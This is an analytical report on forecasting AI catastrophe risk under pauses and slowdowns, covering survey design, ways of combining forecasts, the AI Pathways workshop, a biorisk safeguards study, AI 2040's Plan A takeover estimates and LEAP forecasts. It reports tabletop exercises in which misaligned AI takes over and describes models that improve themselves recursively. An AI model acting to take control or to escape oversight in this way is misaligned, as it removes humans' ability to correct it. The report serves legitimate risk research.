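In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered a survey, and their median estimate was 25%. This sample is open to objection because most people who go to such a summit already think the risk is serious. The figure matches the concerned group's starting median in 2023, but that is weak confirmation because the two samples probably drew on overlapping communities. The 2023 group came largely through referrals from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and from the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

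The XPT's experts had some of this problem too. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment under the institute's summary that cites the full report. In another comment, a reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

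Superforecasters aren't necessarily neutral. They earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolve within two years, where it often works to assume that little will change. Rosenberg and colleagues found the sceptics somewhat anchored on the belief that the world usually changes slowly. If AI turns out to be an exception, a panel selected for success with that assumption will share the same error.

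A forecaster's profession seems to matter much less. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since June 2025. Its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. When the institute compared those four groups on questions about AI progress, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5% expected by chance. The superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts.

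LEAP's questions in those first waves were about progress, and people who agree about progress can still disagree about danger. The two sides in 2023 agreed about the arrival of powerful AI, but their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of 167. Balancing a panel by occupation may therefore fail to balance its views on AI risk. It would be better to record what participants thought of AI risk before they joined, and to publish results separately for those who started with high estimates and those who started with low ones.

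### A share of panelists is not a probability

Forecasts depend partly on who answers and how they interpret the question. A dispute over LEAP in late 2025 shows that even a specialist institute can easily make a mistake. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

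The experts had answered a different question, which was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A commenter under the announcement objected that a scenario can be the best match without coming true, and that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote may imply a 90% chance of victory.

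An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Three panelists all answer that 22% of the panel will choose "rapid".

| Panelist | What the panelist believes | Answer | Chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kofi | 20% chance of obviously rapid progress, in which case 90% will choose it; otherwise 5% will | 22% (the average of the two cases) | 20% |
| Lena | Progress will be ambiguous, and 22% will certainly choose it | 22% | 0% |
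| Mateo | 30% chance that 60% will choose it; otherwise about 6% will | 22% | 30% |

Kofi could also have answered 5%, since that is the single most likely share, and nothing in the wording rules it out.

The institute revised its announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario, and 28% will say the slow one.

The question was worded oddly because there is no official measure of "rapid progress", and a vote of the panel at least gives a result that can be used to reward people. Anyone asking about a pause will be tempted to do the same, because no measurement will ever show whether a pause lowered the risk. A question such as "What share of experts in 2040 will say that the pause made the world safer?" can be scored, but the answer would reflect the politics of 2040 as well as the effect of the pause. Reporting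 it as the chance that the pause worked would repeat LEAP's mistake.

### Very small probabilities

Most people have little practice with probabilities below 1%, where nearly all the sceptics' estimates of AI risk fall. According to the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people ignore very unlikely events or treat them as impossible until they are asked to think about one, and then they overweight it, so asking raises the estimate.

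For a pause question, that second error grows as the risk is split into more parts. If an organiser asks separately about a plague, a war, a loss of control and so on, a forecaster tends to give each a small positive probability, and the total can easily exceed what the same person would have said about AI catastrophe as a whole. Asking separately about each route to a pause, as suggested earlier for disagreements about how a pause comes about, mostly avoids this problem because the probabilities of the routes have to add up to 100%.

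The response format can matter even more. In a public survey run alongside the XPT, some people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage and others gave it as odds of "1 in X". The median answer was 5% among the first group and 1 in 15 million among the second, about 750,000 times lower. The odds question also included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the examples. A commenter on the XPT summary suspected that the examples mattered and proposed a survey with very rare events beside the percentages and common ones beside the odds.

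An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity under the same summary, thought the effect of the format was probably smaller in the tournament itself, because experts mostly arrived with views of their own and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A critic replied that the difference among the public was so large that experts' answers could shift far less and still move by a factor of a thousand. The employee said that a project on low-probability forecasting was under way. Until somebody tests both formats on experts, it is unclear how much the median of 3% for AI extinction depends on asking for percentages.

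The format also determines whether a questionnaire can record the effect of a pause, such as a sceptic's estimate that a pause would halve the risk from 0.12% to 0.06%.

| What the form accepts | Baseline recorded | Risk under the pause recorded | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 0% | 0% | None |
| One decimal place | 0.1% | 0.1% | None |
| Two decimal places | 0.12% | 0.06% | Halved |
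| "1 in X" | 1 in 833 | 1 in 1,667 | Halved |

One way around the difficulty is to ask for the relative reduction directly: "Of every 100 futures in which AI would have caused a catastrophe without the pause, in how many would the pause have prevented it?" People can answer that with ordinary numbers. But the cost-benefit test uses the absolute reduction, so they still have to give a baseline, and the format of the question can affect that baseline. If the odds format shrinks a person's forecasts with and without the pause by the same factor, the relative reduction stays the same, but the absolute reduction shrinks by that factor.

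Simple checks catch some of the remaining errors. A forecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction can't exceed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and the risk by 2050 can't exceed the risk by 2100. The weighted average in the first section also implies that the overall risk must lie between the risk under the pause and the baseline, so someone who answers 5% overall, 2% under the pause and 4% for the baseline has made a mistake. Software can prompt forecasters to review inconsistent answers before it accepts them.

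### Combining the answers

Organisers usually want one number from the forecasts, and the common choices are the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds. The last method converts each of the n probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the forecasters is right but has no idea which. The highest answers influence it most. A single 50% among ten forecasters adds five percentage points, while changing the lowest answer from 0.1% to 0.0001% barely changes the result. The geometric mean of odds does respond to that change, which makes it attractive when people disagree by factors of ten, but a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

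There is some evidence for using the median to combine forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that taking the median of the XPT participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. But this result covers only questions that have already resolved, so it provides little evidence about which method is best for rare disasters at the end of the century.

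The choice between mean and median matters. The sceptics' mean in 2023 was 0.46%, almost four times their median. Across all 22 participants, the mean is about 12.1% and the median is 2.2%. Every sceptic finished at 2% or below and every concerned participant at 2.4% or above, so the pooled median is the midpoint between the highest sceptic forecast and the lowest concerned one. It also depends on the institute having recruited eleven of each. One more sceptic would have put the median at 2% or below, and one more concerned participant would have put it at 2.4% or above.

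A median also leaves out how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in the LEAP forecasts to disagreement between experts and roughly half to each expert's own uncertainty. The narrow confidence intervals in the XPT report show how much the median would move with a different sample of similar people, so they would be narrow even if every participant were very unsure.

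Each person makes two forecasts, one with a pause and one without, and it matters whether the organiser combines forecasts across people before or after subtracting. In an invented example, five forecasters consider a five-year worldwide halt to frontier training.

| Forecaster | Baseline risk | Risk under the pause | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| Goran | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
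| Hana | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| Igor | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Jin | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| **Median** | **10%** | **4%** | **1 point** |
| **Mean** | **15.2%** | **5.6%** | **9.6 points** |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | **9.1%** | **4.2%** | |

The median reduction in risk that the panel expects from the pause is 1 percentage point. Three of the five forecasters think the pause would cut the risk by a point or less, and the other two think it would cut it by 16 points or more. A press release could truthfully report that the median baseline is 10% and the median risk under the pause is 4%, but most readers would conclude that the panel expects a 6-point reduction, which none of the five does. The 10% is Hana's baseline, and the 4% is the risk that Goran and Igor each forecast under the pause.

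This can't happen with means, because the mean reduction always equals the difference between the mean risks. Combining the forecasters' odds with and without a pause gives a reduction of 4.9 points, which again matches no forecaster's estimate. If a pause were justified only when it removed at least 5 points of risk, it would meet that threshold by the difference of medians and by the mean, but not by the median reduction or the combined odds.

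When some forecasters think a pause would raise the risk, the median change in their forecasts and the change in their median forecast can even have opposite signs. Suppose three people put the risk at 1%, 5% and 10% without a pause, and at 2%, 6% and 3% respectively with one. The median change is an increase of one percentage point, but the median forecast falls from 5% to 3%.

An organiser can avoid most of this by collecting both forecasts from the same people, calculating each person's reduction before taking the median, and publishing each pair of forecasts anonymously. Asking half of a panel for the baseline and the other half for the risk under a pause would stop people from adjusting one answer to fit the other, but it would make the median reduction impossible to calculate because nobody would have given both numbers.

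## Forecasts of risk under a restriction or a negotiated slowdown

Several groups have forecast AI outcomes both with and without a particular policy measure. Most of the measures are narrower than a worldwide halt, and some of the outcomes are only steps towards a catastrophe. The forecasts still show how much effect people expect restrictions to have, and which parts of the method would work for estimating risk under a pause.

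### The AI Pathways workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people took part, some of them experienced Metaculus forecasters and others experts in AI or AI policy, but on average only five or six answered each question. The organisers published medians and warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them.

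The organisers first described four possible worlds in 2030. In one of them, "The Pause Perdures", no AI system is much more capable than GPT-4, because society has chosen a limit and enforces it through laws and institutions. In another, "Crash on Takeoff", humanity is extinct.

The participants who worked on the pause scenario wrote a history of how the pause came about. A terrorist cell uses an AI model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China joins in return for access to AI chips, which inspectors can track and shut down remotely. The description is fairly complete, but the organisers never asked how likely a catastrophe would be under such a pause.

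They asked instead how likely various policies were, and what difference some of the policies would make to AI development.

| Policy or commitment | Deadline | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the computing power used in training | 2027 | 15% |
| Required reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% |
| Chip firmware that tracks usage | 2028 | 7% |
| API restrictions on AI models calling themselves | 2027 | 7% |
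| Those API restrictions and export controls on models | 2027 | 5% |
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment | Before 2027 | 50% |
| A US–China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs | 2030 | 16% |

The API restrictions were a response to programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which had appeared shortly before the workshop. These programs are "wrappers" that let a language model set itself tasks and call itself again to carry them out. The worry was recursive self-improvement, in which the model would rewrite its own wrapper and use each improvement to make further ones. API restrictions would block the calls it needs to do this. Export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a model above a stated level of power, since people could run such a model without going through a company's API.

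Participants put the chance of recursive self-improvement by this route at 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them, a relative reduction of 26%. They put it at 60% with both API restrictions and export controls, compared with 90% with only one of these policies or neither, a relative reduction of 33%.

These figures seem to show that API restrictions do most of the work. But participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance and the two policies together a 5% chance, so five out of every seven futures with API restrictions also have export controls. If x is the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone, then

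67% = (5/7 × 60%) + (2/7 × x),

which makes x 84.5%. API restrictions alone would therefore lower the chance by only 5.5 percentage points, and most of the benefit would depend on having both policies. The result is fragile. If the chance of both policies were 4% instead of 5%, x would be 76%, and medians from such small groups don't have to be consistent with each other anyway. Still, a forecast that assumes one policy can include the effects of others that tend to come with it, and the same would be true of a forecast that assumes a pause.

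The workshop's median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030, with the usual 10% threshold, was 2%. If all of the danger came from self-improving models of this kind, and the API restrictions changed nothing else, the restrictions would lower that risk to about 1.5%. Nobody at the workshop made these two assumptions.

The participants also gave an 80% chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030. To count, a disaster only had to prompt a public statement of concern from a head of state, cabinet member or similar official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Either 2% or 80% could therefore be cited as the workshop's forecast of an AI catastrophe.

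Limits on computing power might also intensify racing by increasing the number of developers at the frontier. Participants put the chance of more than ten such developers in 2030 at 68% with limits and 51% without them, partly because limits would keep the leading companies from pulling ahead by buying more chips. The group that discussed this still thought the slower progress would probably matter more.

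### How some of the workshop's forecasts turned out

The 15% forecast for required reporting of large training runs looks too low. In October 2023, about six months after the workshop, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so whether the forecast event occurred depends on whether a rule had to exist at some point before the deadline or still be in force at the deadline.

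The 50% forecast for a joint commitment by three large labs is harder to judge. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below certain thresholds. But the companies were to set those thresholds themselves, so a strict reader might say they hadn't agreed to any particular constraint.

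Participants also gave a 45% chance that the open-source community would have an equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027. Meta released one in July 2024, if a model that anyone can download counts as open source. Participants gave a 40% chance that both main candidates would discuss AI meaningfully in the 2024 US presidential debates, where it came up only in passing.

Four outcomes are too few to test anyone's calibration, and two of them are arguable. They also don't test the forecasts of 90% and 67%, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the kind of API restrictions the workshop had in mind.

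### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

The most thorough application of the method to AI is a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Participants gave one forecast for the world as it stood, others assuming AI had reached particular capabilities, and others with safeguards added.

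Most of the experts were well qualified. Of the 46, 78% had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

| Supposition | Median expert's risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

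The safeguards on AI models would stop users from "jailbreaking" them (tricking them into answering forbidden requests) and would require companies to keep the most capable models' weights private. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run it and remove its restrictions. The screening rule would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders.

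In the influenza scenario, these measures lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%. AI had raised the risk by 0.95 points, so the measures remove nearly nine-tenths of that increase. These are differences between medians, so they may not match the reduction that a typical expert expected.

The generalists gave similar answers to the experts, unlike in the 2022 tournament, perhaps partly because the subject was narrower. Epidemics have a history, the deadline was close, and the suppositions described skills that researchers could test. However, both groups also made the same mistake. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025.

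The forecast of 0.3% therefore rested partly on a belief about AI that was out of date within months. An expert who forecast 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists could have given that event at most a 20% chance, because that chance multiplied by 1.5% can't exceed 0.3%. Once the event had happened, the 1.5% forecast, five times higher, became the more relevant one, whereas an unconditional forecast would have become obsolete.

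### Adapting the study to a pause

The 10% threshold for a catastrophe in this report is about 8,000 times the death toll of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, so a 68% cut in the risk of such an epidemic doesn't imply a similar cut in the risk of a catastrophe. The study's method is easier to apply to a pause than its numbers are. A hypothetical version for a pause could look like this.

| Step | Biorisk study | Pause version |
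|---|---|---|
| As things stand | Risk of the epidemic in 2028 | Risk of an AI catastrophe before 2048 |
| Capability reached | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | By 2030, AI systems can do a research lab's work for a month without help |
| Measure added | The same capability, with model safeguards and DNA screening | The same capability, followed at once by a worldwide five-year halt to frontier training |

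The middle step shows why forecasters disagree. Two people may value the halt very differently only because one expects the capability in 2030 and the other in 2060. With the capability fixed, any remaining disagreement is about the danger itself or the halt's effects.

The pause version also needs its later deadline, because a pause may only postpone a disaster. A forecast for a single year suits the safeguards in the biorisk study, because they either work in 2028 or they don't.

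A halt also differs from safeguards because it can stop AI from reaching a capability in the first place, so the organiser has to specify whether the halt comes before or after the capability. A halt to training would do nothing about abilities that models on sale already have, and the virology result suggests that some of the biological danger comes from such abilities. Safeguards and DNA screening address that danger directly. A panel that forecast risk under a halt, under safeguards, and under both together could show how much a halt adds to ordinary safeguards, which may be less than a comparison between a halt and no policy would suggest.

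### AI 2040: Plan A

Published forecasts about a negotiated slowdown come mainly from people who propose one. The AI Futures Project is a research non-profit whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding the race, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In the plan, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

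*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary of the plan and its supplements, gives the timetable. In 2029, the two governments declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause new training runs while existing models keep operating. Research restarts in 2030, nearly all of it public. By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments hold it at that level while researchers work out how to make stronger systems safe. The move to superintelligence resumes in 2040.

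Plan A contains two pauses inside a longer slowdown. Development stops for about six months in the first, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says the group is advocating a pause in one sense and "very much" not in another, because AI would still transform the economy, with output doubling every year. A forecast that assumes Plan A also includes the effects of its other measures, such as public research, inspections and switches for disabling data centres if the deal collapses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pauses.

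### The authors' estimates of risk

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and he compares this risk to Russian roulette. If the present race continues instead, he thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not.

His overall figure makes the comparison slightly more precise. TIMEWELL explains that the 70% widely attributed to him is the chance of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, of which extinction is only one form. The interview summary puts the authors' estimate of the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. If his overall risk is 70% and his risk under the plan is 15%, the weighted average from the first section gives a risk without the plan of 73% for a 5% chance of adoption and 84% for a 20% chance. The plan would then lower the risk by 58 to 69 percentage points. This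 calculation assumes that "total catastrophe" and the catastrophe in the 70% are the same event, which they may not be.

Eli Lifland, another of the authors, wrote a supplement comparing the plan with its alternatives. Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. The estimate for Plan A is 72%, which implies a 28% risk of takeover.

| Alternative to Plan A | Risk of takeover | Absolute reduction under Plan A | Relative reduction |
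|---|---|---|---|
| B: the US sabotages China's AI programme and spends its lead on safety | 50% | 22 points | 44% |
| C+: domestic regulation buys time | 55% | 27 points | 49% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 32 points | 53% |
| D: companies race at close to full speed | 75% | 47 points | 63% |

The benefit of Plan A more than doubles depending on which row would happen instead. The authors think Plan D is the likeliest, at 25% to 50%. Weighting the four rows by the midpoint of the authors' range for each gives a baseline risk of about 65%. Plan A would lower that risk by about 37 points, so each percentage point added to its chance of adoption would lower the overall risk by a little over a third of a point, provided that the plan itself causes the difference. These weights don't exactly match any author's, and they leave out the roughly one-tenth of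 futures that follow none of the listed plans.

Lifland's comparison table, the fullest set of risk estimates for a slowdown, has no row for Plan S, the policy that most resembles a pause. Plan S is an explicit halt that would stop frontier progress for at least a few years. The authors say it might be better than Plan A, but they prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done by the time the race restarts.

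Lifland's estimates include the possibility that a plan fails. Lifland assumes that governments attempt each plan from early 2029 and averages over better and worse ways of carrying it out. The earlier hypothetical question about a five-year ban excluded bans that break down, so the same forecaster should give a lower risk for that question.

The risk also depends on what counts as failure. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover but a 42% chance of a "great future". The 30-point gap covers futures in which people keep control of AI but things still go less than very well, for example because a dictator uses it to hold power. Someone who counts the worst of these futures as existential catastrophes would put the risk under Plan A between 28% and 58%.

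### How the authors reached their numbers

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The supplement describes the figures as rough best guesses and lists some of the quantities they are based on.

| | Plan A | Plan D |
|---|---|---|
| Time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over | About 6 years | About 1 year |
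| Safety research by people | 1 million researcher-years | 200 researcher-years |
| Computing power for safety, in years of use of a standard AI chip | 100 billion | 500,000 |

Plan A has 5,000 times as much human safety research as Plan D and 200,000 times as much computing power for it, and its risk of takeover is 28%, compared with 75% under Plan D. The risk that remains despite these extra resources presumably comes partly from governments carrying out the plan badly and partly from the chance that the problem is very hard.

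The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Roughly ten of them began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. About two ended with misaligned AI taking over. In those, governments had restricted computing power without requiring open research, safety work had made little progress, and a new administration had lifted the limits. In another, researchers aligned the AI systems, but the US president became a dictator.

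Two takeovers in ten games is close to Lifland's 28% but doesn't confirm it, because in the group's standard exercises the person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned. The result therefore partly reflects that player's opinion about how likely misalignment is. The exercises are more informative about politics. Players under pressure found ways to abandon a slowdown, some of which a forecaster might not have thought of.

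The authors' estimates also differ widely. For Plan C, Kokotajlo and lead author Thomas Larsen put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20%. For Plan D, the estimates range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo). For Plan A, they all fall between 19% and 30%. The authors therefore disagree mostly about the risk without Plan A. Moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's estimate and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's.

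In an earlier set of estimates, Greenblatt (2025) sorted possible futures into plans with the same letters. He put the risk of takeover at 7% under a Plan A with ten years of internationally coordinated caution, and at 75% under a Plan E in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. His later estimate for Plan A, 19% or more, is at least two and a half times the earlier one. The definitions changed between the two documents, and an average over good and bad attempts should be riskier than a plan that goes as intended, so anyone quoting either figure should say which plan it assumes.

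All of these forecasters helped write or develop the plan they were judging, and all consider AI very dangerous. Their estimates are best read as explanations of why they recommend the plan.

### The odds of adoption

Estimates of how likely the plan is have changed. The range in the late-July interview was 5–20%, and the supplement that Hamamoto read in October gave 3–15% across five authors. The first range also covers "something like" Plan A, which could explain the difference. But Kokotajlo did change his estimate of the chance that policymakers adopt the plan, and he explains why in an episode that Lawfare lists.

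The timing of the plan also affects the estimates. Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but the plan's international deal begins in 2029. By his forecast, there is therefore about a 50% chance that the deal would come too late to prevent full automation. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

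In August 2026 the group published several options for such domestic rules, which Hamamoto lists. One is a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of models that companies use only internally. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A third would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power, perhaps 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can inspect. Forecasters could condition on any of these more easily than on Plan A, because an inspector could check a single rule and forecasters wouldn't have to imagine ten years of diplomacy.

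### Objections to the numbers

Some critics doubt that the plan would slow AI as much as the estimates assume. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that regulators couldn't slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two. In the reader's example, an Indian company makes its model smarter in a way that standard tests miss, and other companies copy the method during the months an overworked American agency takes to respond.

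If that is right, and nothing else in the plan makes up for it, Plan A's risk on Lifland's estimates could be much higher. Doubling Plan D's one-year transition would give two years instead of six. Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 55% under Plan C+, which gives about a year and a half, and at 50% under Plan B, which gives two to three years. Plan A's risk would then be closer to 50% than to 28%, though public research might still make it safer than other plans of the same length. One of the authors defended the plan in the same thread by pointing to its attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

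The same reader preferred destroying a large share of existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. The reader estimated that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, which would make the end of the treaty much less dangerous. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would give its owner little advantage in a world full of legal AI, might give it a decisive one after everyone else had destroyed their chips. The reader thought there was a more than 70% chance that spies would discover such a project.

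The plan's estimate of hidden chips is also uncertain. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the other 1.5%. The plan's main text puts the hidden share at no more than about 1%. The difference is small, but a hidden share several times larger could give a cheating government that advantage before the planned end of the slowdown.

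A second commenter made the opposite objection, that the plan does far too little. This person put the chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the major labs continue anything like their present work, and thought that complicated rules which let research continue would hardly lower it. The commenter admitted to having only skimmed the plan. Plan A has almost no value in this commenter's view because the danger would remain, and the eleven sceptics in the 2023 project would also see almost no value in it, since they think there is little danger to remove. Support for this kind of slowdown comes mainly from people in between, who think the risk is high but that a few more years of work would greatly reduce it.

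According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that there was any realistic path to the 50% economic growth that the authors expect in 2032. Their claim that a slowdown would be cheap rests on very fast growth during it. But AI too weak to produce that growth may also be less dangerous than they think, so the criticism weakens both the claim that the plan is affordable and the claim that it is necessary.

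In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that delaying AI to work longer on safety lowers the risk from AI but leaves more time for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. He thinks the point at which further delay raises the total risk is decades away, not centuries.

### How much safer a pause makes AI, and how safe is enough

The organiser of an informal online poll about "AGI doom" asked readers for the lowest probability of doom at which developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would be unacceptable. The organiser suggested that they consider how much safer a pause of years or decades could make it, but the poll did not collect those estimates, so it provides no figure for risk under a pause.

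The median answer from readers in the poll was that even a 1% chance of doom would make developing AGI unacceptable, although only five to seven people answered that part. Kokotajlo's 15% estimate for Plan A is fifteen times as high. He still recommends the plan because he thinks the alternative, a race, would probably end in a loss of control, whereas the readers were asked only what risk would be too much.

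## Forecasts of risk under slow and rapid AI progress

The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members how likely an AI catastrophe would be if AI progressed slowly, and how likely if it progressed rapidly. The answers come closer than most forecasts to a comparison of risk with and without a pause, and people will be tempted to use them as one, but the organisers didn't ask about a pause.

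### LEAP's ninth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel these questions in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel started in 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 completed both the first and eighth waves.

Both scenarios describe AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is "merely a capable assistant to human workers". In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Catastrophe had its usual meaning, but the question about AI counted only catastrophes directly caused by AI. The first four columns below give the median expert's answers and the gap between them, and the last gives the ratio of one answer to the other.

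| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |

The institute's headline was that rapid progress raises the risk "roughly 5x". That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The 2030 ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the slow-progress forecast. If that forecast had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, two probabilities few people can tell apart, the ratio would have been 5, while the difference between the slow and rapid forecasts would have fallen only from 0.92 to 0.8 percentage points.

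The larger early ratio probably also has a real cause, which is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not in later years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still an assistant, so there is little it could do by then that would kill 800 million people, but it can improve afterward. If the medians are treated as one person's forecasts, risk in the slow scenario grows by 0.92 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, more than eleven times what had accumulated before 2030, and the risk per year more than doubles. In the rapid scenario, the risk per year is about 0.2% both before and after 2030.

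The panel's views on when powerful AI will arrive fit this reading. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happened. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. An expert who supposes slow progress to 2030 may well expect such a system later in the century, so the 2% by 2100 includes any risk from it.

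### Superforecasters, the public and the spread

For the 10% catastrophe, the institute's written summary gives only the median expert's numbers, without a range. It does compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

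Superforecasters gave a higher median than experts for the smaller event, which is surprising because in the 2022 tournament they thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than experts did. They may be sceptical of unprecedented disasters but not of AI accidents. They may also have become more worried since 2022. The medians for the smaller event can't separate these explanations, and they don't imply that superforecasters also gave the higher number for the 10% catastrophe.

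Experts and superforecasters both thought that the smaller event, if it happened at all, had a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance by 2035 of about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

One forecast from outside the LEAP panel was much higher than the panel's median. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. The median LEAP expert gave a 5% chance of a far smaller disaster by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Estimating how much each expects a pause to reduce risk would require forecasts from both people under both slow and rapid progress.

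### How much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI

The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put this risk at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. To avoid the problem with comparing medians, the institute also calculated the ratio of AI risk to total risk for each respondent. The median ratio was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

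These shares allow a rough check on a common objection to slowing down, that AI might prevent other disasters. Under rapid progress, other causes account for 5 of the 15 percentage points of risk. Under slow progress, a 2% AI risk that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of 6.7%, which leaves almost the same amount, 4.7 points, for other causes. If experts had expected rapid AI to remove much of the danger from pandemics or war, the risk from other causes should have been clearly lower under rapid progress. However, the 6.7% combines a median with a median share, so this comparison could easily miss a difference of a point or so. Experts may also have expected AI to prevent some disasters and worsen others by about as much.

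The respondents disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected this and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since one respondent might count a war that begins with a faulty AI warning system as an AI catastrophe while another counts it as a war, even though both think it equally likely. A pause that prevented the war would then reduce AI risk only under the first respondent's definition.

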